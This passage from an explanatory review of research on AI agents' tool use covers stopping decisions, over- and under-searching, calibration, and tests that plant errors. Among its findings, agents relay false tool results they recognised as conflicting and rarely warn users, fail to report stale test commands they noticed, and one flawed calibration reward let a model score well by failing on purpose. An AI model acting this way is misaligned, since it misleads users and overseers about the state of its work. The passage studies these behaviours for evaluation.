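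The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can tell that it hasn't succeeded. The search questions combine several clues, such as the height of a building and the year of a wedding. An agent can often tell when it hasn't found an answer that fits them all, so it keeps searching. A coding agent can write a plausible fix within a few steps and may get no sign that the fix is wrong unless it runs a test. This would explain why failed searches run long while failed coding runs can be short.

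A search agent can also stop on a wrong answer that seems to fit. One question gave clues pointing to Idaho and asked for the region's official bird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and named a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 tested one state after another against the clues and got it right. GLM's mistake looks much like overconfidence, but the number of searches doesn't reveal it, since GLM made 38 and Kimi made 37.

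Coding agents also receive warnings about as often in failed runs as in successful ones. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones included a visible sign of an error, but agents responded to these signs far more consistently in the successful runs. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found series of consecutive checks in both correct and incorrect runs, and concludes that telling useful correction from repeated failure requires looking at what each check found and what the agent did next.

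Model strength could explain part of the conflict. The weak coding agents included old models that finished quickly, while the weakest search agent kept going. In each study, the failed runs on a shared task resemble the runs of that study's weak agents. Different weak agents might have shrunk or reversed either result.

The search result is more reliable than the coding result. Wrong runs were longer both when each agent was compared with itself across questions and when different agents answered the same question. The first comparison holds model strength constant and the second holds question difficulty constant, so two separate distortions in the same direction would be needed to produce both findings. In the coding study, the two comparisons contradict each other. Liu and Zhu also repeated the search study with four of the agents on the live web, where the most accurate agent again made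 the fewest calls.

Even so, long searches probably don't cause wrong answers. Liu and Zhu treat the number of searches as a symptom, since an agent searches longer at least partly because it is failing. Forcing gpt-oss-120b to stop after 14 searches would probably make it fail sooner, and wouldn't make it perform as well as GLM 5.1.

### Comparing an agent with itself

The fairest comparison runs the same model with the same software on the same task several times. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times each on every task in SWE-bench Verified. For a given model and task, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest.

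Accuracy rose modestly from the run with the fewest tokens to the one with the next fewest, then levelled off. The runs that used more tokens viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Token count is a reasonable stand-in for the number of calls here, because the model rereads the whole history of the run at every step. In *Beyond Task Success*, the median correlation between the two counts was 0.88.

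Neither difficulty nor model strength can explain this pattern. It suggests that an agent's shortest runs sometimes leave out something useful, while its longest runs mostly add repetition. The effect is small, but the extra calls may help somewhat more than they appear to. A run that takes a wrong turn early tends to become longer and is also more likely to fail, which makes long runs look worse.

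Anyone with an agent and a set of typical tasks can run the same comparison. Tasks of medium difficulty are the most useful because they are the most likely to produce both successes and failures. If an agent solves a task 60% of the time, ten runs will almost certainly include both. If it solves each task 95% of the time, about 60% of the tasks will have no failures in ten runs and can't be used in the comparison.

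It is best to calculate the difference for each task before averaging, because one very long run can otherwise dominate the result. *AlphaDiana* reports an extreme case. Tool use made up 61.0% of all steps in a group of 75 failed runs, but all of the tool-use steps came from a single run. The average of each run's share was 1.3%.

Counting runs that include a particular check is more informative than counting all calls. For the upload task, this would mean comparing the success rates of runs that opened the program file and runs that didn't. A difference would still leave some doubt about whether opening the file was the cause, since an agent that opens the right file may also do other things right in that run. Telling the agent to open the file in a randomly chosen half of the runs would remove most of that doubt.

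## Testing whether a call was needed and whether stopping was justified

The most direct way to find out whether an agent needed a call is to ask the model the same question repeatedly with its tools switched off, as suggested earlier for the second agent's guess at the setting's name.

*Tool necessity* is whether a given model needs a tool for a given question, judged by how reliably it answers without one. A small model may need a calculator for 867 × 671 even if a large one doesn't. Much of the earlier research ignored such differences between models and had a person or a strong model decide once, for all models, whether each question called for a tool.

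### Asking again without tools

Cheng and colleagues, whose calculator experiment came up earlier, ran this test on four small models. They used 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to sums with more than thirty terms, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it answered incorrectly in any of ten attempts without tools. They then compared this with whether the model called the tool when one was available.

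Every question then falls into one of four groups. These are the shares for two of the models:

| Model and questions | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 8.4% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, factual | 7.1% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% |

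The two middle columns show cases where the model made a call it didn't need or didn't make one it needed. Depending on the model, these cases make up 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B often called the calculator when it didn't need to, and seldom skipped it when it did. On factual questions, it skipped necessary searches more often than it made unnecessary ones. Someone who had watched it use the calculator for easy sums might have thought it was cautious and trusted it to look up facts.

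The calls were only loosely related to need. The four models searched on 26% to 43% of the factual questions they needed help with and on 17% to 34% of those they didn't. Llama-3.2-3B did even worse on arithmetic, where an observer could learn almost nothing from counting its calls. It used the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of the problems it could reliably do alone.

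Some of these mismatches are harmless. A model that is right nine times in ten will fail the ten-run test about two times in three, and skipping the tool may still be sensible if a wrong answer would do little harm. The test also doesn't show that the tool would have helped, since a web search about a common falsehood can easily return the falsehood.

### Models that register the need and don't act on it

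The internal probes described earlier suggest that many of the wrong decisions came after the model had internally represented the need for a call. Cheng and colleagues found many clear-cut cases in which the probe gave a near-certain prediction and the model did the opposite.

The researchers also compared two patterns in the models' internal activity, one that predicts whether the model needs a tool and one that predicts whether it is about to call one. In the last layers, just before the model starts its reply, the two patterns were almost unrelated. The same was true of Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model. Strengthening or weakening the pattern that predicts calls reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, which is good evidence that this pattern drives the calls. The researchers had no equivalent test for the pattern that predicts need, so the evidence that the model internally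 represents its need for a tool is still only correlational.

It would take less work to ask the model whether it needs a tool. Cheng and colleagues had each model reply yes or no to this before it answered the question. Llama-3.1-8B replied no for all 817 factual questions, though it had got 228 of them wrong at least once in ten attempts. Asking also changed whether the models then called a tool. Qwen3-8B reversed its decision on 49% of the arithmetic problems, so its behaviour after being asked was a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

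### Easy, borderline and impossible tasks

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark of tasks whose difficulty the researchers could control. Its 18 simulated environments cover three reasons to use a tool: the numbers may be too large to compute reliably, the model may not know the fact, or the procedure may have too many steps to keep track of. Most models can do the easy tasks without a tool, but the hard ones are nearly impossible that way. Some of the hard tasks ask about people and events that the researchers made up, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

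They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed when forced to answer without one. Passing this single attempt is a looser standard than giving ten correct answers in a row, which a model that is right 80% of the time would do only 11% of the time.

By default, the six models in this study made roughly one to two calls per task. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Overuse was the usual fault here, whereas three of the four models in the study by Cheng and colleagues mostly underused the calculator. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, which called the calculator on just 19% of the problems in Cheng and colleagues' study. The tools, prompts and questions all differed, and any of them could explain the contrast, so it is safest to test an agent on the kind of work it will do.

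Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For a version of Qwen3-4B, making one fewer call per task on average lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy barely fell on either. Having the models first reason about whether they needed a tool helped some of them on easy tasks, but it cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model repeatedly wrote that it would call a tool, then failed to produce a valid call.

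Sun and colleagues also trained probes. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. They then used the probe's prediction to write the opening of the model's reply, such as a sentence saying that the model could solve the problem directly. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

Their title claims slightly more than this evidence supports, because these probes, like the earlier ones, may only be detecting how hard a task looks. The probes also worked within each difficulty level, which suggests they detect more than the level itself. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task, so the probes could be distinguishing between those.

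Most users can't use a probe, because it requires access to the model's internal activity, which the companies behind Claude and GPT don't provide. They can rerun a question without tools on any model.

### How many clean runs are enough

Ten right answers in a row are limited evidence that a model is reliable. A model that is right 95% of the time will get ten in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and ten right answers rule out only error rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

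The labels also depend on the number of attempts. When Cheng and colleagues increased the attempts from five to ten and then to fifteen, the average share of factual questions on which the models needed a tool rose from 22.5% to 28.2% and then to 31.4%. It would presumably keep rising with more attempts, because a model that is even slightly unreliable on a question will eventually get it wrong.

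How many runs are enough depends on the break-even error rate of the check in question. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the number of clean runs *n* has to satisfy

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05,

which for small *p* means about 3/*p* runs.

| Check, from the earlier examples | Break-even error rate | Clean runs required |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute test upload | 1.7% | about 180 |
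| Reading a file before editing it | 0.37% | about 800 |
| Quick check before a 100-hour loss | 0.0037% | about 81,000 |

Eight hundred runs is a lot of work to justify skipping a 12-second file read. The test is more useful for showing that a call was needed. If the model gets the setting's name wrong in three out of ten runs, those ten runs are enough to show that the agent should have looked it up.

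Pooling similar questions, such as ten runs on each of 80 setting names, is a faster way to reach 800 runs. The result then applies to the average question, so a name that the model always gets wrong can go unnoticed if it always gets the other 79 right.

The tester also needs the correct answers. Otherwise they can only check whether the ten answers agree, and a model that has learned a common falsehood will repeat it ten times.

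Some facts need checking however accurate the model has been in the past, because they can change. A model may have stated a program's default upload limit correctly in a thousand runs, but the next user may have a newer version with a different default. Past accuracy is even less relevant to facts that don't exist until the run, such as whether the tests pass after the latest edit.

### Does stopping follow the evidence?

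An agent can be right to call a tool and still stop at the wrong time. *Over-search* is searching when the agent already knows the answer or has found it, and *under-search* is answering before it has enough evidence. One run can't show whether the agent stopped because of what it had found. Testing this requires changing what the agent finds and checking whether it stops at a different point.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a rigged search tool. Each question required facts from two encyclopedia articles and had its own collection of ten paragraphs. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph belonging to some other question. In one condition it failed every time. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, worked at first and failed from the third result on, or never failed. An agent that always gave up quickly, or never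 gave up, would therefore do badly in some of the conditions. Each agent had eight actions, including submitting its answer.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether the result had been useful or useless. The original conversation never included the question, so the question couldn't affect the run.

The agents whose verdicts the researchers collected called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but mostly kept searching. Even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

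On further copies of the conversation, the researchers asked three of the models to estimate their chances if they continued and if they answered at once. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them, so ignorance of the odds doesn't explain the failure to stop.

### Comparing histories at the same step

To measure whether useless results made an agent more likely to stop, Zhang and colleagues couldn't simply compare long strings of useless results with short ones. A long string takes more steps, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action, whatever it has found, would seem to be responding to the evidence. They compared different histories at the same step instead:

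Δ = P(answers, if every result so far was useless) − P(answers, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful).

The difference is zero for an agent that stops on a fixed schedule, positive for one that becomes more likely to stop as useless results accumulate, and negative for one that tends to answer after finding something useful.

Without intervention, the four open models scored between −0.02 and −0.11. A negative score isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that found something useful earlier has a good reason to answer. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of useless results separately. For the three smaller models, each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

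The agents may have had no reason to stop, because the basic prompt didn't mention that actions would run out and calls carried no penalty. So the researchers tried prompts that stated the limit of eight actions, showed how many remained and warned that a missing answer counted as wrong. The three smaller models answered much more often with these prompts, but when the tool was failing, 51% to 79% of their answers came on the last possible action. Deducting 0.05 points per call, against 1 point for a correct answer, didn't make them answer earlier.

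### Why success rates hide the difference

The remedy that worked was to stop letting the agent decide when to stop. The surrounding software tracked whether the agent judged each result useful and, once the agent had judged five in a row useless, left answering as the only option. This table compares that rule with telling the agent its budget. Success is averaged over all six tool conditions.

| Model | Success, budget stated | Success, enforced rule | Δ, budget stated | Δ, enforced rule |
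|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8% | 23.7% | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 32.8% | −0.10 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4% | 47.4% | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.1% | 57.2% | 0.00 | +0.33 |

The success rates are nearly the same for three of the four models, and for Qwen2.5-7B the rate is clearly higher when the budget is stated. You can't tell from success rates alone that one set of agents was responding to the evidence and the other mostly to the deadline or the clock. The positive scores in the last column are expected because the rule forces them.

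When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the three smaller models that knew their budget typically waited until the sixteenth action to answer when the tool was failing. They made about twice as many calls and got no more answers right. Under the enforced rule, each model answered at the same action as before. Anyone can run this test on an agent that reads its own limits. If the stopping point moves when the limit changes but the evidence stays the same, the limit determined when the agent stopped.

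Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for the deadline does no harm when calls are free. The enforced rule can also make agents stop too early. They set its limit at five failures because that worked best in trials with tools that recovered within three. In an extra condition where the tool recovered only after five, the rule made Qwen3-8B give up just too soon and lowered its success rate by 21 percentage points. Across the original six conditions, the rule raised success rates by 2.6 to 9.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the four open models, compared with leaving the agents alone.

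Writing the same rule into the prompt or showing the agent a running count of its useless results worked much less well. A crude detector that flagged results with few words in common with the question did about as well as the agent's own verdicts. The agents lacked a way to turn a long string of bad results into a decision, and a few lines of ordinary code could provide one.

### Early stops that ignored the evidence

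The most telling results for judging a short run come from changes that made agents stop sooner. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool was permanently broken, up from 11% with the mode off. This increase is not enough to show good judgement, because the same agent also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions when the tool recovered after two failures. Its Δ score was +0.01, meaning it was no more ready to answer after a string of useless results than after a history that included something useful.

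Qwen3-8B behaved similarly once the prompt allowed it to answer from its own knowledge. When the tool started working after three failures, the model had answered 55% of questions before it could receive a real result.

The logs of such runs are short and make the agent look decisive. When the tool is broken, quitting early saves calls and loses little. An observer who saw only the broken-tool runs would credit the agent with noticing that the tool was broken, but it quit roughly as quickly when the tool was about to recover.

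Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to stopping on the evidence without help. At the same step, it answered 12 percentage points more often after a long failure than after a short one. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have taken effect. It also had the highest success rate of the agents tested, so the strongest current models may do better still. However, one model and 100 questions are weak evidence for a trend.

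### Measuring answers that come too soon

Broken tools mostly reveal agents that search for too long. Searching too little is harder to measure because someone has to decide what evidence would have been enough.

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined each step in runs by two search agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, on questions that require several facts. For each search, they gave the model its run up to just before the search and had it answer that part of the question from memory. If the answer matched the one it gave after searching, they counted the search as over-search. For each step without a search, they compared the agent's conclusion with a stronger model's answer and counted a mismatch as under-search.

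| Agent | Searches it could have skipped | Steps without a search that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34% |

The columns can't show whether over-search or under-search is the bigger problem, because over-search is a share of searches and under-search is a share of the remaining steps. Both labels are also rough. A search that confirms what the model already believed counts as over-search, even though it may have been a check worth making. A step without a search can go wrong because the agent reasoned badly from evidence it already had, and then another search might not have helped.

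Wu and colleagues also compared the number of searches with the number of reasoning steps that the makers of one question set had listed for each question. Search-R1 was right 31% of the time when the two numbers matched, 20% when it searched fewer times and 17% when it searched more. For R1-Searcher, the figures were 32%, 13% and 17%. This fits the idea that each question has a right amount of searching, although harder questions may have made both too few and too many searches more likely.

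In *MetaRAG*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the model's own confidence to judge whether a search was needed. At each step they asked the model whether it could answer the question confidently, and subtracted the probability of "No" from the probability of "Yes". They counted under-search when the result was negative and the agent answered anyway, and over-search when it was positive and the agent searched.

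This measure detects doubt that an agent ignored, but it misses overconfidence. An agent that answers because it is wrongly sure it has enough evidence still receives the full consistency score. Qi and colleagues guarded against this in training by rewarding consistency only when the final answer was right. To check the results, they had a separate model, GLM-5.1, read each run and judge whether the agent should have searched again before answering. The judge excluded cases where the agent had enough evidence but reasoned badly from it.

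In one of their examples, an agent needed a guitarist's nationality. It identified the guitarist as Vivian Campbell, but instead of looking up Campbell's nationality, it gave the band's.

The outside judge found that an agent trained with an existing method answered too soon in 35.6% of runs, compared with 30.1% for the MetaRAG agent. The MetaRAG agent was also slightly more accurate (41.7% against 39.8%) and made more searches per question (1.60 against 1.32). The judge could see the correct answers, so it may have been more likely to call the evidence insufficient when the agent was wrong, and may have failed to flag some correct answers that were lucky guesses.

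### Teaching an agent when it has enough

Training seems to reduce under-search only modestly. Wu and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers only if it had also been confident in the wording of its searches, and under-search fell from 42.0% to 34.7% of the steps where the model didn't search. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026), a controller interrupted the agent during training to stop it after several searches of little value or to prompt one more when it quit early. The trained agents beat Search-R1 by about nine percentage points, but part of the gain came from showing the agent short extracts before full passages.

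A more basic difficulty is that a model can learn the wrong cue for stopping. Suppose it trains on examples of doctors who stop asking questions once they can make a diagnosis. Successful interviews tend to end late, so the model may learn to stop after a long conversation.

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) removed that cue by training on near-identical pairs of conversations. They took simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, cut each one off at every possible point, and had a separate model attempt a diagnosis fifty times from each shortened version. They looked for conversations where one question and its answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and treated the point after that answer as the place to stop. They then replaced that last question with a different one, chosen so that the success rate stayed below 30%. The two versions were the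 same length and differed only in the last exchange, but the model should stop after the first and continue after the second. The training examples also included written reasons for each decision.

The models differed in when they stopped. The original model was unlikely to stop at any point. Ordinary training made it more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had revealed, while training on the pairs made it likely to stop when it got the decisive answer. The model trained on the pairs also beat a policy of always asking a fixed number of questions. On skin conditions, which weren't part of the training, its advantage shrank, and the model with ordinary training did worse than the fixed-number policy.

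It is less clear that the written reasons helped. In a test on 102 conversations, the original model correctly chose between stopping and continuing 57% of the time. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 85%, but training on the pairs with reasons raised it only to 66%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version without reasons had overfit to this kind of example, and the version with reasons did better in some of their other tests. Their measure of how often a model stopped at exactly the right point used only 51 conversations, so small differences between versions on that measure mean little.

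The pairs can also be used to test an agent without any training. In the upload example, one could save the first agent's run just after it opened the program file, replace the file's contents with code of the same length that doesn't mention uploads, and let the agent continue. If the agent now looks elsewhere for the setting's name, its decision to stop looking depended on what it had read. If it adds the same line to the configuration file, it would have done so whatever the program file contained, and the call to open that file, which made it look better informed than the second agent, had no effect.

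## Testing whether the agent's confidence is earned

The direct test for overconfidence is to ask an agent for its chance of success on many tasks, then compare its estimates with how often it succeeds. Another test doesn't rely on the agent's estimates. The tester inserts a *planted error*, a deliberate mistake that only a check would reveal, and sees whether the agent catches it.

### Predicted and actual success

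Kaddour and colleagues ran the first test with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines across four files on average. For each task, a separate agent using the same model estimated the chance of success. It made one estimate before the work began, based on reading the code without running it, and another after seeing the finished fix. In a third version, it had to look for bugs in the finished fix before making its estimate.

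| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

With 100 tasks, a 35% success rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so chance can't explain a 38-point gap.

The estimates were too high, and they also ranked the fixes poorly. When one successful fix and one failed fix were picked at random, GPT-5.2 Codex's estimate after the work was higher for the successful one 58% of the time, compared with 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Guessing would give 50%. Estimates that are too high can still be useful if they rank fixes well. If every estimate were 38 points too high, a user could subtract 38 and learn which fixes were most likely to fail.

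Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better, at 62%, 64% and 53%. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. On one task in the browser qutebrowser, the early estimate was 45% because the agent might not know the exact name of a Chromium setting. After the work, the estimate rose to 82%, but the fix was wrong. The second agent in the upload example had the same problem with `upload_timeout`.

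The study is too small to show that asking for estimates early is better. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex runs from 50% to 75% before the work and from 46% to 70% after it. But the difference is in the same direction for all three models, so early estimates are a reasonable default.

The researchers also asked for estimates during the work. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, but it fell at least as far on tasks Claude went on to solve as on tasks it failed. Stopping runs because Claude's confidence was dropping would also have stopped runs that would have succeeded.

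### Reviewing for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. It also raised the number of steps per review from 12.7 to 23.4 and the cost from $0.23 to $0.52.

Looking for bugs sometimes made a reviewer's estimate more accurate. One failed fix for the website Open Library added a single line so that a search would fetch a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would drop the identifier from the response, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

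For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the search for bugs lowered estimates by 11 points on fixes that worked and 12 points on fixes that didn't. The average estimate moved closer to the true success rate only because that rate was low. A user could have improved the match far more without the bug search, by rescaling the ordinary estimates to fit the model's past results.

The other two models may have learned something from the search. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on broken fixes and 5 on working ones, while Claude's fell by 16 and 8. But neither difference is statistically significant, and Gemini's comparison included only 22 successes.

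The *Brier score* combines both kinds of fault. It is the average squared difference between the estimate, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. Giving every task a 35% chance, GPT-5.2 Codex's actual success rate, would score 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. The ordinary reviews scored 0.40 and the bug-finding reviews 0.31. Kaddour and colleagues compared six ways of producing an estimate, and for every model, none scored better than giving each task that model's overall success rate.

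Rescaling can correct a model's average confidence without fixing this weakness. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) rescaled models' estimates on two sets of programming problems. The estimates became much better as probabilities, but they were still little better than the overall pass rate at predicting success.

Newer models also struggle to review code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to judge finished code, half of it right and half wrong. The models' verdicts were correct 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Stricter models mostly rejected more of both the correct and the wrong code. The wrong code was hard to spot because agents had already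 submitted it as finished, but this is also the code a user most needs a reviewer to catch.

Before relying on an agent's estimates, a user needs a record of how accurate they have been. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks the model for its chance of success five times before each task, averages the answers, and compares the average with the success rate over repeated attempts at the same task. To find the margin of error, it resamples whole tasks instead of single attempts, because attempts at one task tend to turn out alike. The same record shows whether failures get lower estimates than successes, which matters more than how well the estimates match the success rate on average if the user wants to decide which runs to inspect.

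### Search raises confidence and running code lowers it

An agent's confidence also depends on the tool it has just used. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, when prompted to use a tool, and after training to use one. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in each setting.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
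|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (general knowledge) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (several linked facts) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often stops with an error, whereas a search nearly always returns something, so searching may make the model more confident even when it hasn't found the answer. If so, a single search is a poor reason to trust an agent that then stops.

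The table covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show that code made the model better calibrated overall. When the researchers merely prompted the model to use code, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 48.6%, more than its confidence did. Only the trained version was both more accurate and less sure of its mistakes. The study tested search on factual questions and code on mathematics, so the subject may explain part of the contrast between them.

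Training can improve calibration, but a careless reward can improve it by making the model worse. One reward that Xuan and colleagues tried was

R = y − (q − y)²,

where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With zero confidence, a right answer and a wrong answer both earn nothing, so a model loses nothing by failing on purpose and admitting it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way became very well calibrated on a new set of questions, but its accuracy there was 24.4%, compared with 40.7% under ordinary training. A revised reward that always pays more for a right answer kept accuracy at 40.9% and still cut the average calibration error from 44 points to 15.

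### When a tool returns something false

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave instead of asking them for a probability. It gave 14 models a search engine, a helper agent that summarised documents, and a tool for running code, and altered the part of each result that mattered. If the question was who leads Germany, for instance, the search results might name a former chancellor.

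The agents' final answers repeated the plausible falsehood 68.0% of the time for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations. Even when the search results gave an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, the agents repeated it 12.6% of the time.

A model is often right to trust a search engine over its own memory, especially about who holds an office. So the stronger evidence comes from questions the model answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. On these, it replaced the right answer with a plausible falsehood 56.4% of the time for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for calculations. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so between 33% and 40% of the time.

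When two Qwen models accepted a false calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Nearly every model made more calls when the code tool returned false numbers, so an observer who counted calls would have rated these runs as more careful than usual. But across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a falsehood warned the user.

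Instructions helped a little. These are the shares of falsehoods that six of the models repeated under different prompts:

| Added instruction | Search | Summaries | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |

Comparing with prior knowledge also lowered accuracy when the search results were honest, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Verifying had no such cost.

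More tool calls would have been of limited help here. The researchers fixed one false answer for each question in advance, and their code tool altered every number it printed, so a second call would probably have returned the same false answer. The experiment is good evidence that models trust their tools too much, but weaker evidence that they skip checks, because they often had no accurate tool to check with.

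### Deferring to a tool that is often wrong

Wang and Vemuri (2026) used an imperfect model as the tool in *When the Tool Decides*, so they didn't need to falsify anything. The model sorted research papers into 40 subjects using the links between papers, and was right on 30% to 71% of them, depending on how similar the linked papers were. Agents could call the tool up to six times per paper. Besides a subject, they could ask for a score designed to flag papers the tool was likely to get wrong.

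The agents' answers matched the tool's 60% of the time with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 97% with the 3-billion model and 98% with the 7-billion model. In 83% of cases, the 7-billion model made one call, took the subject, and never requested the warning score.

Following the tool was defensible in itself, since without it the largest model was right on only 16% to 42% of the papers. The researchers also wrote rules for when to distrust the tool, based on four signs of uncertainty, but these did barely better than always following it. The agents could easily have asked for a warning and didn't, though the study doesn't show how much it would have helped.

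We also can't conclude from this result that stronger models generally defer more, because these models were all small and from one family, and the prompt told them to consult the tool. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally repeated fewer falsehoods, although the advantage didn't hold for every tool.

### A check has to change what the agent does

A tool call made to check something helps only if the agent examines the result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) altered flight reservations so that the return date came before the outbound date. Both dates were in the same tool result, so an agent could see that something was wrong without another call, but the agent used the false date in all 149 runs.

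A second fault was harder to see. The tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't, and the agent could find out only by opening the reservation again. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those it never saw the contrary evidence, in 27 it saw the evidence only after relying on the report, and in 17 it saw the evidence first and relied on the report anyway. So 84 of the 101 failures came from not looking in time, which the total alone wouldn't have shown.

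When Smyth and colleagues planted defects in sets of files, agents also missed them mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. More reading would have caught many of the missed defects, but agents still overlooked about one in six when they had all the necessary lines.

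Agents notice an error message much more readily than a wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put faults into 24 multi-step tasks. Six models treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error, and 58.8% of the time when it returned a believable wrong value. They reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms. Versions of the models that reason before answering noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions. When Kraishan told two of the models to check after every call whether the result was as expected, the share of wrong values they noticed stayed at about 60%.

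### Planting errors in the agent's own work

Anyone can run such a test by planting errors in a disposable copy of a project, much as the Berlin researchers gave people an aid that was sometimes wrong. Three kinds of error suit the upload example.

| Planted error | What would reveal it | Clean control | Damage if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale fact: the project's notes name a configuration file that the service no longer reads | Opening the program file that loads the settings | The notes name the right file | The edit has no effect |
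| Renamed setting: the program accepts only `upload_timeout_seconds`, but an old example uses `upload_timeout` | Opening the same program file | The example uses the new name | The limit stays at 30 seconds |
| False test report: the test command runs no tests and reports success | Reading how many tests ran, or uploading a file | The command runs the tests | The agent reports a broken change as finished |

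Faults like these also occur naturally. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of the instruction files for AI tools had never changed since they were added. For 24 days, one such file in OpenAI's Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined how agents handled an outdated test command that appeared to pass because it ran no tests. Agents that noticed the problem while working didn't reliably mention it in their final message.

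The most important requirement is that the agent can discover the error with its tools before it needs to act. He et al. used a fault only after recording a sequence of permitted calls that would expose it in time. Smyth et al. confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they had removed it. Without such a trial, a tester may blame the agent for missing something that no check could have found.

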